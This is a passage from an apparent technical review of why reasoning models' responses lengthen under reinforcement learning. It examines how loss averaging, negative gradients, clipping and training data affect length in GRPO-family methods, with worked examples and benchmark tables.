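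Tsilivis and colleagues prove two theorems about a simplified model made of linear predictors. In the first, ordinary training leads to the two habits above, with long answers appearing about as often as in the data, and greedy decoding fails when they make up less than a third of the data. In the second, STaR then makes long answers more common at the rate in the formula and reaches perfect greedy accuracy after a number of rounds proportional to $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$. Total training stays manageable if long answers aren't exponentially rare. The second theorem assumes a reward that checks the whole calculation, whereas RLVR usually checks only the final answer.

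Their experiments with transformers, the kind of network behind language models, mostly behaved the same way, including with GRPO and a reward for the final answer alone. With $d=50$ and a quarter of the solutions long, a model was still guessing under greedy decoding after training on millions of examples. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 100% within a small number of samples and lengthened its greedy answers from 1 token to 50. When they started reinforcement learning too early, however, answers sometimes got longer without becoming accurate, because the model had learned the form of a long solution but couldn't yet carry it out.

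In another version, the data also contained medium-length solutions that skip every other running product. After reinforcement learning from an early checkpoint, almost all answers were long. Starting from a later checkpoint, when the model had also learned the medium form, produced a mix of long and medium answers. Adding a length penalty at the later checkpoint gave a model that was accurate and brief, but the same penalty at the early checkpoint made training fail. The answer length that results from rewarding correctness therefore depends on which methods the model can already carry out, and it may be longer than necessary.

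The theory supports the first premise. A small transformer has the capacity to compute parity in one step, but it can't learn to do so from a realistic number of examples, so it needs the long form. The theory doesn't need the second premise. A long parity answer is a single calculation with no retries or checks, so longer reasoning can help without the model ever judging its own work.

Results from real language models partly fit this account. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on grade-school mathematics problems, giving worked solutions for only 5% of them and just the answer for the rest. Training with GRPO then quickly raised the model's accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned on worked solutions for every problem, and its responses got longer. Accuracy and length kept rising after that, and the responses stopped resembling the fine-tuning data. They suggest that the model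 was by then drawing on its original pre-training. When they removed every worked solution from the fine-tuning data, two checkpoints still learned to solve the problems, but their responses did not get longer.

### What failed answers do to the end token

STaR trains only on correct answers, but GRPO also makes wrong answers less likely. Setlur and colleagues argue that these "negative gradients" cause much of the increase in length. Suppose a response gives a wrong answer and stops. The update makes the end token less likely along with the rest of the response, so other tokens gain probability at that position. If the model already sometimes writes "Wait" and checks its work, that continuation becomes more likely. When the check leads to a right answer, the positive advantage reinforces the whole sequence.

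To test this, they compared GRPO with a version that ignores all responses with negative advantages. On Countdown, attempts per response and response length levelled off in the altered version, accuracy was lower, and the model's choice of next token became much less varied. On harder mathematics problems, the differences went in the same direction. On multiplication without the extra fine-tuning, where the model is poor at checking, ignoring the negative advantages made little difference to accuracy or the number of checks. Both versions averaged the loss over all tokens, so GRPO's division by each response's length can't explain the gap.

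They also simulated a policy that chooses among 100 actions, only one of which is right, and a "stop" action that starts out more likely than any other. With negative gradients, average length rose from 15 actions to 45. Once the policy was finding the right action regularly, it learned to choose it sooner, and length fell while reward rose. Without negative gradients, neither length nor reward rose. The simulation divided the loss by sequence length, which weakens the penalty on long failures, so some of the growth in length may come from that division.

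The simulation also suggests a second way for growth in length to end. Length in the parity task reaches the longest form available and stays there, whereas in the simulation it falls because the model's early guesses get better. Setlur and colleagues did not see this fall in their language models, and they think shortcuts to the right answer are much harder for those models to find.

For reward to select long correct responses, the updates also have to reinforce them. *ReSPO* (Chen, Ban and Hsieh, 2026) describes how this can fail when training uses the same batch for several updates. GRPO weights a token's update by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling. If other updates have since cut the probability of a token in a correct response to a hundredth of its value at sampling, the token's own update gets only a hundredth of the usual weight, just when reinforcement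 is most needed. The paper reports that this happens to some long correct responses early in training.

### Changing the training problems

If hard problems drive the growth, changing the problems should change the length. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that takes images and text, with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a variant of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for each response instead of one for each token. Response length collapsed when they trained on ViRL39k, a dataset of questions about charts, diagrams and science, but grew when they added DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They attribute the difference to the more complex reasoning that the added problems require.

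Since the algorithm was the same in both runs, the data must have caused the difference. The mathematics problems probably led to longer answers from the start, which would raise the average length but wouldn't make it keep rising during training.

It is less clear how the data did this. Models also get more answers wrong on harder problems, and according to Liu and colleagues' own analysis, a loss that averages within each response pushes length up when accuracy is low and down when it is high. The GSPO loss averages this way, so the added problems could have lengthened responses even if long answers were no more likely to be right. To separate the two explanations, one would have to repeat the swap with a loss without this bias, or report the lengths of correct and wrong answers to the same problems.

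The longer answers also did little for accuracy on the tests that Liu and colleagues used. Across six benchmarks of reasoning about images, the model trained with GSPO averaged 43.6 both when its responses had collapsed in length and when they had grown. Long reasoning may help more on other tasks, but on this evidence a model's answers can get longer without the model becoming more capable.

### Shorter answers to the same problem

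The main objection to this argument is that correct answers tend to be shorter than wrong ones. This is partly because models write longer answers to harder problems and get more of them wrong, but correct answers are often shorter even when researchers compare answers to the same problem.

In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 responses to each question from four strong reasoning models. For each question they selected the response with the shortest reasoning, the one with the longest and a random one, excluding responses whose reasoning hit the token limit. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition problems.

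| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The longest response did worst in every case, even though these are hard problems. Hassid and colleagues also found that harder questions need longer reasoning. These findings are compatible because a hard question might need 15,000 tokens and an easy one 5,000, but a 25,000-token response to the hard question may still be a sign that something has gone wrong.

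*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) also finds that shorter answers to the same question are generally more accurate. On mathematics, the effect is stronger for harder questions. This is a bigger problem for the argument, because the third premise predicts the opposite if it is read as a claim about which finished responses are right.

Even comparisons of responses to the same question are usually averaged over many questions, which can hide a few where longer responses do better. *To Think or Not to Think* introduces a training method that checks each question separately. It splits the sampled responses into a shorter half and a longer half, then adds a small reward for being shorter or longer, depending on which half was more accurate. After this training, Qwen3-4B used 37% fewer tokens on average, so the shorter half was probably more accurate on most of the questions that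 affected its training.

The same paper trained Qwen3-1.7B with a simple length penalty and compared each question's accuracy before and after. Answers got shorter at every level of difficulty. Accuracy often improved on questions that the original model had solved 25% to 50% of the time, and it barely changed on the hardest questions. On these questions at least, the original model had been generating tokens that did not help it answer correctly.

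All of these models had already learned to reason at length when they were measured. But growth in RLVR often starts from a base model that writes a few hundred tokens, where many failures may come from stopping too soon. The same-question evidence is therefore a stronger objection to this explanation of late growth than of early growth. The direction of causation is also uncertain. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) sorts questions by how many of ten responses are right, and leaves open whether models write more because they recognize a hard question or whether the extra text introduces errors.

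### What has to hold on hard problems

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability 0.1, and the model recognizes success and stops. After each failure it gives up with probability $s$ and otherwise tries again. Its chance of success and its average number of attempts are

$$\text{success}=\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9s},\qquad \text{attempts}=\frac{1}{0.1+0.9s}$$

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and may give up after each failure. If it gives up after half of its failures, it averages 1.8 attempts and succeeds 18% of the time. If it gives up after a tenth of them, it averages 5.3 attempts and succeeds 53% of the time, nearly three times as often. Yet within each case, correct and wrong responses have the same average length, because a response that ends at a given attempt is equally likely to be correct whichever attempt that is. The covariance of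 length and reward is therefore zero.

A limit of ten attempts makes the comparison look worse. The persistent model now succeeds 46% of the time. Its correct responses average 3.9 attempts and its wrong ones 5.3, because some failures use all ten. Stopping sooner would return its success rate to 18%, although someone who compared those lengths might conclude that the model should write less.

A reward for correctness favours persistence here because every response that gives up is wrong. The updates make the end token less likely after a failed attempt. Because all responses share the same parameters, this shifts probability from short wrong responses to longer ones, both correct and wrong. Responses can therefore grow longer because the extra length helps the model reach correct answers, even when longer responses aren't correct more often than shorter ones.

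The third premise should therefore be about what happens when the model continues from the point where it would have stopped. Real models check imperfectly, so continuing can also spoil a right answer. Let $a$ be the chance that the current answer is right, $f$ the chance that continuing fixes a wrong answer, and $b$ the chance that it breaks a right one. Continuing helps if

$$(1-a)f>ab$$

With $f=0.2$ and $b=0.1$, continuing to reason raises an accuracy of 30% to 41% but lowers an accuracy of 80% to 76%. The break-even point is 67%. So with the same ability to check, longer reasoning can help on hard problems and hurt on easy ones. It doesn't help on problems the model has no chance of solving, because $f$ is then zero.

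Measuring $f$ and $b$ requires an intervention, such as blocking a model's end token to force it to continue, because they can't be determined from the lengths and accuracies of finished responses.

### Evidence for a best length

If continuing to reason helps at first but later does harm, accuracy should peak at some intermediate length. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) looked for such a peak in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. They trained many versions of three models, varying only the method and strength of length control, and plotted each version's accuracy against its average response length.

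In many cases accuracy rose with length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. Qwen3-4B-Base trained with a length penalty reached 24.7% on AIME 2024 with responses of about 6,600 tokens, while the version without the penalty scored 19.5% and averaged more than 12,000 tokens. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B also peaked on all four mathematics benchmarks and on programming problems. The peak remained when Nohara and colleagues doubled the evaluation limit to 64,000 tokens, so it wasn't just the result of cutting off long answers.

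The versions that reasoned longest could still find the right answer. Nohara and colleagues also recorded the most common answer among a model's responses to each problem. As average length increased, that answer was right on more problems, even where the accuracy of individual responses had stopped improving. But a growing share of responses differed from the most common answer. One possible reason is that long responses sometimes reach the right answer and then abandon it, which would correspond to a high $b$, though the researchers didn't follow individual responses to check this.

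On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose almost steadily with length for two of the three models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. This is the clearest support in these experiments for the idea that longer reasoning helps on hard problems. But Qwen3-4B-Base also solved only about a fifth to a quarter of AIME 2024, where extra length lowered its accuracy, so difficulty alone doesn't determine whether length helps. Each AIME set has just 30 problems, so a few of them could account for the difference between the results on the two sets.

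A reward for correctness can explain growth up to the best length, but less easily growth beyond that. Unless the training problems needed much longer answers than AIME 2024 does, something else lengthened Qwen3-4B-Base's answers from 6,600 tokens to 12,000. That run averaged the loss over all tokens together, so the cause wasn't GRPO's division of each response's loss by its own length.

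## Dividing each response's loss by its length

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, by Liu and colleagues, makes the best-known argument that answers grow partly as a side effect of the training formula. GRPO divides each response's loss by its number of tokens, so by their account it reinforces short correct answers more than long ones and penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones. Wrong answers should then get longer as training continues, even if the extra text doesn't help. An effect on length that comes from how the loss is computed, rather than from the reward, is called a length bias.

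### The weight on each token

On the first update with a new batch, and without the divergence penalty, response $o_i$ contributes this to the GRPO update:

$$\frac{\hat{A}_i}{|o_i|}\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})$$

Each term in the sum is a weight multiplied by the direction in which to move the parameters to make one token more probable. The weight is the advantage divided by the length of the response.

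In the earlier group of four responses, half were correct, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The last column of the table shows the weights from dividing every response's loss by 1,000 instead of by its length.

| Response | Advantage | Weight per token, GRPO | Weight per token, fixed divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Correct, 400 tokens | +1 | +0.0025 | +0.001 |
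| Wrong, 200 tokens | −1 | −0.005 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

Under GRPO, each token of the 200-token wrong answer gets five times the penalty of each token in the 1,000-token one. A light enough penalty can even make a wrong answer more likely. Suppose the model has already gone wrong and will give one of these two answers, each with probability one half. Their weights are −0.005 and −0.001, which average −0.003. Because the two probabilities must add up to 1, only each weight's difference from that average matters. The difference is −0.002 for the 200-token answer and +0.002 for the 1,000-token answer, so training shifts probability to the longer one. With the fixed divisor, the two weights are equal and the probabilities stay the same.

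The same comparison between the two correct answers favours the shorter one, so GRPO's division pushes length in both directions at once. To find the net effect on the group, treat each response as a single choice, as in the earlier example. The change in average length is then proportional to the covariance of length and weight. A group's advantages average zero, so this simplifies to

$$\mathrm{Cov}\Big(L,\frac{A}{L}\Big)=\overline{A}-\overline{L}\cdot\overline{\Big(\frac{A}{L}\Big)}=-\,\overline{L}\cdot\overline{\Big(\frac{A}{L}\Big)}$$

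where the bars are averages over the group. Length grows if the average weight per token is negative. In the table it is about +0.0016, mostly because of the 100-token correct answer, so this group gets shorter.

Now suppose the 100-token answer had been wrong too. One response in four is then correct, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, and the weights, in the order of the table, are −0.0058, +0.0043, −0.0029 and −0.0006. Their average is −0.0012, so length grows. With a fixed divisor, the same group would have made responses slightly shorter, because the correct answer has 400 tokens and the wrong ones average 433. Dividing by length reverses the direction of change here because it penalizes the shortest wrong answer so heavily.

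### Does a low success rate push length up?

*Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that on hard training sets, where most responses are wrong, dividing by length makes responses longer until the model can solve most of the questions. This isn't quite right, because it considers only the wrong responses. If 15 of 16 responses are wrong, each wrong response has an advantage of −0.26, but the correct one has an advantage of +3.87, equal in magnitude to the other 15 combined.

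*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging within each response preserves this balance at any success rate. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu and colleagues conclude from the balance that the length bias doesn't matter much in GRPO, though they think it matters more in GSPO, which clips many more tokens. If length were unrelated to correctness, the formula above would give no net change, however hard the problems were.

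But equal totals don't rule out an effect. A model's stopping behaviour may change once an attempt has started to go wrong, for instance if it tries one idea after another. If so, training can lengthen failing attempts while it shortens successful ones. When the success rate is low, as on a hard training set, the average length can then grow because most attempts are failing ones.

### An objection about the numerator

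*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* objects to the whole argument on the grounds that a longer response has more terms in the sum as well as a larger divisor. This is true of the objective's value. On the first update, all the probability ratios are 1, so the 200-token and 1,000-token wrong answers each contribute exactly −1.

The update, however, depends on the gradient. Each token in the longer answer still gets a fifth of the weight, and the extra tokens make up for this only if their gradients point in similar directions. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) sampled 128 responses to one mathematics problem from Qwen2.5-7B and measured how far each response's summed gradient lay from the average. The squared distance grew roughly in proportion to length. By that measure, a response five times as long has a gradient about 2.2 times as large before dividing by length and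 0.45 times as large afterward. The measurement mostly captures noise and covers only one problem and part of one layer, but it suggests that the summed gradient grows more slowly than the response's length.

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* proves that, of two correct answers, the shorter generally gets the stronger reinforcement. This result also agrees with Liu and colleagues about the direction of the effect. The proof uses the ratio of the two lengths, which appears only because each response's loss is divided by its length.

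Another of its theorems shows that, whatever the divisor, the loss falls when the end token becomes less likely after a wrong answer or more likely after a correct one. Training on wrong answers can therefore make a model less likely to stop even after developers remove the length bias, as Setlur and colleagues' experiments on negative gradients suggest.

### A fixed divisor

Liu and colleagues' remedy comes from the basic theory of reinforcement learning. The direction that raises the expected reward fastest is

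$$\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathbb{E}\Big[r\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\Big]$$

The sum appears because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum. Subtracting a baseline from $r$, such as the group's average reward, reduces the noise in the estimate without changing its expected direction. The derivation does not divide by the length of the response.

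Liu and colleagues therefore use constant-divisor averaging, which replaces $|o_i|$ with a number that stays the same for every response, such as the token cap. The choice of number changes the size of the gradient but not its direction, much like a change in the learning rate. Their method, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), also leaves out the division by the group's standard deviation.

Liu and colleagues call Dr. GRPO unbiased, meaning that its updates point, on average, towards higher expected reward. It can still change the length of answers. It would shorten them in the four-response group, where the correct ones are shorter on average, and lengthen them on a problem where longer answers succeed more often.

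The fixed divisor leaves more noise in the gradient than GRPO's division does, because long responses have the noisiest gradients and GRPO's division scales them down. Under the formulas in *VL Norm*, the noise relative to the size of the expected gradient would be about 40% higher with the fixed divisor, for responses of the four lengths in the table. *VL Norm* proposes weights meant to keep the noise low without changing the expected gradient's direction. It derives them by treating every response's gradient as an equally valid estimate of the same quantity, regardless of the response's length.

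### The same division in PPO code

PPO's usual objective sums the loss over the tokens of a response without dividing by the response's length. Growth in response length under PPO would therefore seem to be evidence against Liu and colleagues' explanation.

They checked the code of five open-source projects, and all five divided the loss by response length anyway. Three of these, trl, OpenRLHF and verl, are libraries that many research groups use to train models. The other two, Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Zero, were attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results. The mismatch between formula and code existed before DeepSeek published GRPO.

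Liu and colleagues suspect that the habit of dividing by length came from pretraining. Developers pack pretraining text into blocks of a fixed length, so taking the mean over a block divides the loss by a constant and keeps the numbers in a convenient range. In reinforcement learning, the same code divides by a length that varies between responses.

Reward and response length rose together under PPO in Open-Reasoner-Zero, but given the audit, that run can't show that the rise happens without division by length. A published formula is poor evidence of whether the loss was divided by length, both for PPO and for R1-Zero itself.

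At least some of this software has since changed its default settings. *Sample More to Think Less* (Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that verl and trl use token-mean averaging by default for GRPO. Developers can still overlook the setting, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns about a "hidden length bias" from the choice of average.

### Training without the division

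Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model. Both runs used competition problems from the MATH dataset, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

At first, length and reward rose together in both runs. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's responses kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO held their length under control. On five mathematics benchmarks, the trained Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were also much shorter than the GRPO model's. Liu and colleagues report that the change did not harm accuracy.

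Responses also grew longer early in training under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by length, so that division can't have been the only cause of the early growth. Response lengths under GRPO and Dr. GRPO diverged later, when reward was rising slowly and extra tokens were bringing few new correct answers.

They then gave Llama-3.2-3B, a base model that is weak at mathematics, further pretraining on mathematical text. With GRPO, accuracy and length rose together, as they had in R1-Zero. Dr. GRPO greatly reduced the growth in length, which suggests that much of that growth didn't come from the model learning to reason at length. The model could still learn without the division by length. One version, with pretraining on question-and-answer text, improved from an average of 0.1% on the five benchmarks to 20.7% under Dr. GRPO.

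These comparisons can't separate the effects of Dr. GRPO's two changes. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves, which may itself affect response length.

### Separating the two changes

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, made the changes one at a time. He trained OLMo-2-1B, another small base model, on grade-school word problems, first replacing only the length divisor with a constant and then also dropping the standard deviation. Accuracy hardly differed. Across these and two other variants, accuracy averaged over two runs ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, and repeating a single variant could shift the result by almost two points. Hou doesn't give response lengths for each variant, but there was little growth to explain, since 200 steps of standard GRPO lengthened responses from about 107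 tokens to between 126 and 136.

Nohara and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect on length. They kept the division by the standard deviation and compared two ways of averaging the loss: GRPO's, which averages within each response, and token-mean averaging, which gives all tokens in a group equal weight apart from their advantages. With GRPO's averaging, Qwen3-1.7B-Base's wrong answers became much longer than its correct ones, and training was unstable. DRPO, another algorithm that divides by each response's length, produced a similar gap in length.

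On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, by contrast, training with GRPO's rule was stable. Nohara and colleagues trace the difference to how much responses to the same problem vary in length. At the start of training, the standard deviation of length within a problem was 110% of the mean for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 45% for the R1-Distill model. For the Qwen3 model, a response one standard deviation longer than average would be 2.1 times the average length, so each of its tokens would get 48% of the weight of a token in an average-length response. For the R1-Distill model, such a response would be 1.45 times the average length, and each token would get 69% of the weight. The bias should therefore be strongest in base models, which haven't yet settled on one style of answer.

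Another experiment by Nohara and colleagues unintentionally tests the idea more severely. Shrivastava and colleagues had proposed Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO) to keep answers short. It samples extra responses to each problem and trains only on some of them, for example the shortest. In Shrivastava and colleagues' runs, GFPO removed 46% to 71% of the growth in length. When Nohara and colleagues sampled 16 responses and kept the 8 shortest, answers ended up longer than without the filter in both models they tried.

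They suspect that discarding the long responses also removed the penalty on long wrong ones. If so, GFPO reproduced the length bias in an extreme form by cutting the weight on long wrong answers to zero. It isn't clear why the two groups got opposite results, but one possible reason is that Shrivastava and colleagues' reward already gave less credit to long correct answers.

In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested the role of wrong answers by using GRPO to train some models only on correct responses and others only on wrong ones. Training on correct responses favoured short answers, and training on wrong ones favoured long answers. The effect is visible when the token limit in testing drops from 32,768 to 8,192. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on wrong responses then lost 3.9 points on AIME 2024, while one trained only on correct responses lost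 1.3.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a simpler method, which repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own answers, also produced longer outputs when training included the wrong ones. But leaving out wrong answers removes all of their influence, including the push against stopping that exists no matter what the loss is divided by. These experiments therefore show that wrong answers lengthen responses, but not how much of that comes from dividing by length.

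### Fast growth without the division

The clearest evidence that length can grow for other reasons comes from Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. Microsoft trained it with GRPO on mathematics problems, starting from a model that had already learned to imitate long worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. The training used token-mean averaging, which does not reduce the penalty per token for long wrong answers. Even so, Shrivastava and colleagues report that the average response grew from 4,000 to 14,000 tokens in 100 steps.

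The reward took points off long correct answers, which makes this more surprising in one respect. Because the reward depended directly on length, the run also isn't a clean test of averaging.

The growth was smaller on benchmarks, and it didn't always bring much accuracy:

| Benchmark | Average tokens, before / after | Accuracy, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 10,900 / 14,800 | 64.2% / 72.4% |
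| AIME 2024 | 10,100 / 13,300 | 72.2% / 77.7% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 6,600 / 10,700 | 67.0% / 67.5% |

On GPQA, responses became 62% longer while accuracy rose by half a percentage point. We would expect the length bias to produce this pattern, but here it occurred without GRPO's division by response length. A run that shows the pattern therefore doesn't necessarily have the bias.

Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that, without the division, long wrong answers get a larger total penalty, but long correct answers also get a larger total reinforcement. This may strengthen the wordy style that the model learned by imitation. However, if wrong answers tend to be longer, the penalties should usually outweigh the reinforcement. On AIME 2025, they found that longer responses were more likely to be wrong for 72% of the questions that the model got right only some of the time. Their explanation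 could still hold if the training problems did not follow this pattern, or if updates from long correct answers spread more easily to other responses.

### How much growth the bias can carry

If the length bias were the main cause of growth, wrong answers should lengthen much more than correct ones. R1-Zero doesn't fit this prediction.

Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to R1-Zero and to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained it. They measured the length of the text, not the number of tokens:

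| Average length of text | Base model | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

Correct and wrong answers grew longer by almost the same factor. R1-Zero also solved most of the questions that the base model had got wrong, so its remaining wrong answers probably come from harder questions. That alone should have widened the length gap between wrong and correct answers, so the nearly equal growth is harder to attribute to a bias that favours short correct answers.

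The division's effect could be larger than it appears, for two reasons. Liu and colleagues left out responses that hit the length limit, and these were probably among the longest failures. Correct and wrong answers also come from the same network, so a tendency to write longer wrong answers can spread to correct ones. In that case, the division might have helped lengthen both, if DeepSeek's software used it at all.

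The length bias most convincingly explains why wrong answers keep growing after the reward has levelled off, especially in base models whose responses vary widely in length. The Qwen2.5-1.5B runs suggest that it can account for much of this late growth. It is a much less convincing explanation for the first rise in length, because Dr. GRPO also produced that rise. It can't account for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, where the eightfold increase in the length of correct answers needs a different cause, or at least an additional one.

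## Other ways of averaging the loss and the length trends they produce

Changing only the loss can make responses get shorter during training instead of longer. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu and colleagues trained the vision model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with two losses and kept everything else the same. Its responses got longer under GRPO but kept getting shorter under Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a decline that Liu and colleagues call a collapse.

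The collapse reduced accuracy only slightly. Across six visual reasoning benchmarks, the model averaged 39.2 before training, 44.0 after GRPO and 43.6 after GSPO.

### One probability ratio per response

GSPO replaces GRPO's token ratios with a single ratio for the whole response:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. The objective is the group average of $\min[s_i\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(s_i,1-\varepsilon_{low},1+\varepsilon_{high})\hat{A}_i]$. No division by length appears in it, but the exponent $1/|o_i|$ produces one in the gradient. A response within the clipping limits contributes

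$$\frac{s_i\hat{A}_i}{|o_i|}\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})$$

On the first update with a new batch, every ratio is 1 and the update is identical to GRPO's. The two methods can therefore differ only in later updates on the same batch, after the policy has changed. Liu and colleagues sampled responses to 128 problems at a time and trained on them in mini-batches of 16, so most updates used responses from a slightly older policy.

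Liu and colleagues blame the collapse on clipping. GRPO clips individual tokens, so a response can lose only some of its tokens from the update, whereas GSPO removes all the tokens of a response that passes the limit. They also used Clip-Higher, a common setting that puts the upper limit farther from 1 than the lower limit. A correct response stayed in the update until its ratio rose above 1.0025, and a wrong one until its ratio fell below 0.998. A response of 1,000 tokens reaches the upper limit when it has become about 12 times as likely and the lower limit when it has become about one-seventh as likely, so wrong responses reach their limit after a smaller change.

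By this account, clipping removes more wrong responses than correct ones. The correct ones then dominate the update, and dividing by length gives the shortest of them the most weight per token. This could reverse the trend in the earlier group, which had one correct answer of 400 tokens and wrong answers of 100, 200 and 1,000. With all four answers in the update, dividing by length makes responses longer. If clipping removes the three wrong answers, the update uses only the correct one, and the average length moves from 425 tokens towards 400.

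The explanation also fits Mu and colleagues' finding that training only on correct responses favours short answers. But Liu and colleagues don't report how many correct and wrong responses the clipping removed. They also give only one pair of clipping limits, and it is unclear whether the GRPO run used it. Limits this narrow suit GSPO's averaged ratio, but the ratios of single tokens, which GRPO clips, vary much more.

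### Multiplying the loss by length

Liu and colleagues' own method, Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization (LUSPO), multiplies each response's term in the GSPO objective by the response's length. This cancels the hidden division. With LUSPO, the vision model's responses no longer collapsed. Two text models also gave much longer answers on validation problems than they did after GSPO:

| GSPO / LUSPO | Average tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
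|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 / 3,940 | 11.8% / 14.7% | 11.2% / 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 / 11,014 | 76.7% / 83.6% | 59.2% / 76.3% |

Dr. GRPO removed the same division by length from GRPO, and answers came out shorter. Removing it from GSPO made answers 51% and 63% longer. If Liu and colleagues are right about clipping, the two results are compatible, because the effect of dividing by length depends on which responses remain in the update. Under GRPO, wrong answers count fully, and the division weakens the penalty on long ones. Under GSPO, clipping has already removed many of the wrong answers, so the division mainly favours short correct ones.

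The larger model's gain on AIME 2025 is about five of the 30 problems, and GSPO had barely improved on the 57.2% the model scored before training. Liu and colleagues credit the longer responses, which they say give the model more room to explore. But LUSPO also changes how much each response counts in training, so the comparison can't show that length caused the gain. On the vision benchmarks, LUSPO averaged 45.6, 1.6 points more than GRPO, and about three quarters of that difference came from one benchmark.

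### Token-mean averaging

Token-mean averaging, the rule in DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), gives long and short responses in a group the same relative weights as Dr. GRPO does. But it divides by the total number of tokens, so updates shrink as responses grow, as *VL Norm* points out. If the average response goes from 1,000 tokens to 4,000, the expected gradient falls by a factor of four relative to Dr. GRPO's, although optimizers such as AdamW cancel much of this change in scale.

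Huang and colleagues show in *Balanced Aggregation* that this rule ties the influence of correct and wrong answers to their lengths. Suppose $k$ of $G$ responses are correct. Each correct response has advantage $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. Multiplying the size of each advantage by the number of tokens that carry it gives

$$\text{correct: }\sqrt{k(G-k)}\,\bar{L}_{\text{correct}}\qquad\text{wrong: }\sqrt{k(G-k)}\,\bar{L}_{\text{wrong}}$$

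If wrong answers are on average three times as long as right ones, they get three times the total weight, whatever the success rate. Huang and colleagues call this "sign-length coupling". Sequence-mean averaging avoids it, but only by giving each token in a longer response less weight.

Their alternative, Balanced Aggregation, averages the loss separately over the tokens of the correct responses and the tokens of the wrong ones. It then combines the two averages in proportion to the number of responses in each set. The table shows the weight per token, in thousandths, under each of the three rules for the earlier group with two correct and two wrong answers.

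| | Sequence-mean | Token-mean | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +2.50 | +0.59 | +1.00 |
| Correct, 400 tokens | +0.63 | +0.59 | +1.00 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −1.25 | −0.59 | −0.42 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.25 | −0.59 | −0.42 |
| Total weight, correct / wrong | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.29 / 0.71 | 0.50 / 0.50 |

If we again treat each response as a single choice, the covariance of length and weight gives the effect on length. Under either token-mean averaging or Balanced Aggregation, all correct answers to a problem have one weight and all wrong answers another, so length grows only if the correct answers are longer on average. Under sequence-mean averaging, weights vary among the correct answers and among the wrong ones, so length can grow even when the correct answers are not longer on average.

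*Cliff* (2026), which proposes rewards based on a response's first mistake, states the same condition for GRPO in general, concluding that GRPO encourages longer answers only when correct answers are longer than wrong ones. That holds if every token counts equally, but not if the loss divides by each response's length. In the group with one correct answer of 400 tokens and three wrong ones averaging 433, the division made responses longer even though the correct answer was shorter than the wrong ones' average.

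Huang and colleagues' training curves give indirect evidence that longer answers to a problem tended to receive lower rewards. While the probability ratios stay close to 1, the token-mean loss equals the negative of the covariance between length and advantage within each problem, divided by average length. This loss stayed far above zero when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two sets of mathematics problems, so the covariance was negative and token-mean averaging should have pushed length down. If wrong answers are usually longer, token-mean averaging pushes length down in most runs, which makes the fast growth in the length of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's answers under the same rule harder to explain.

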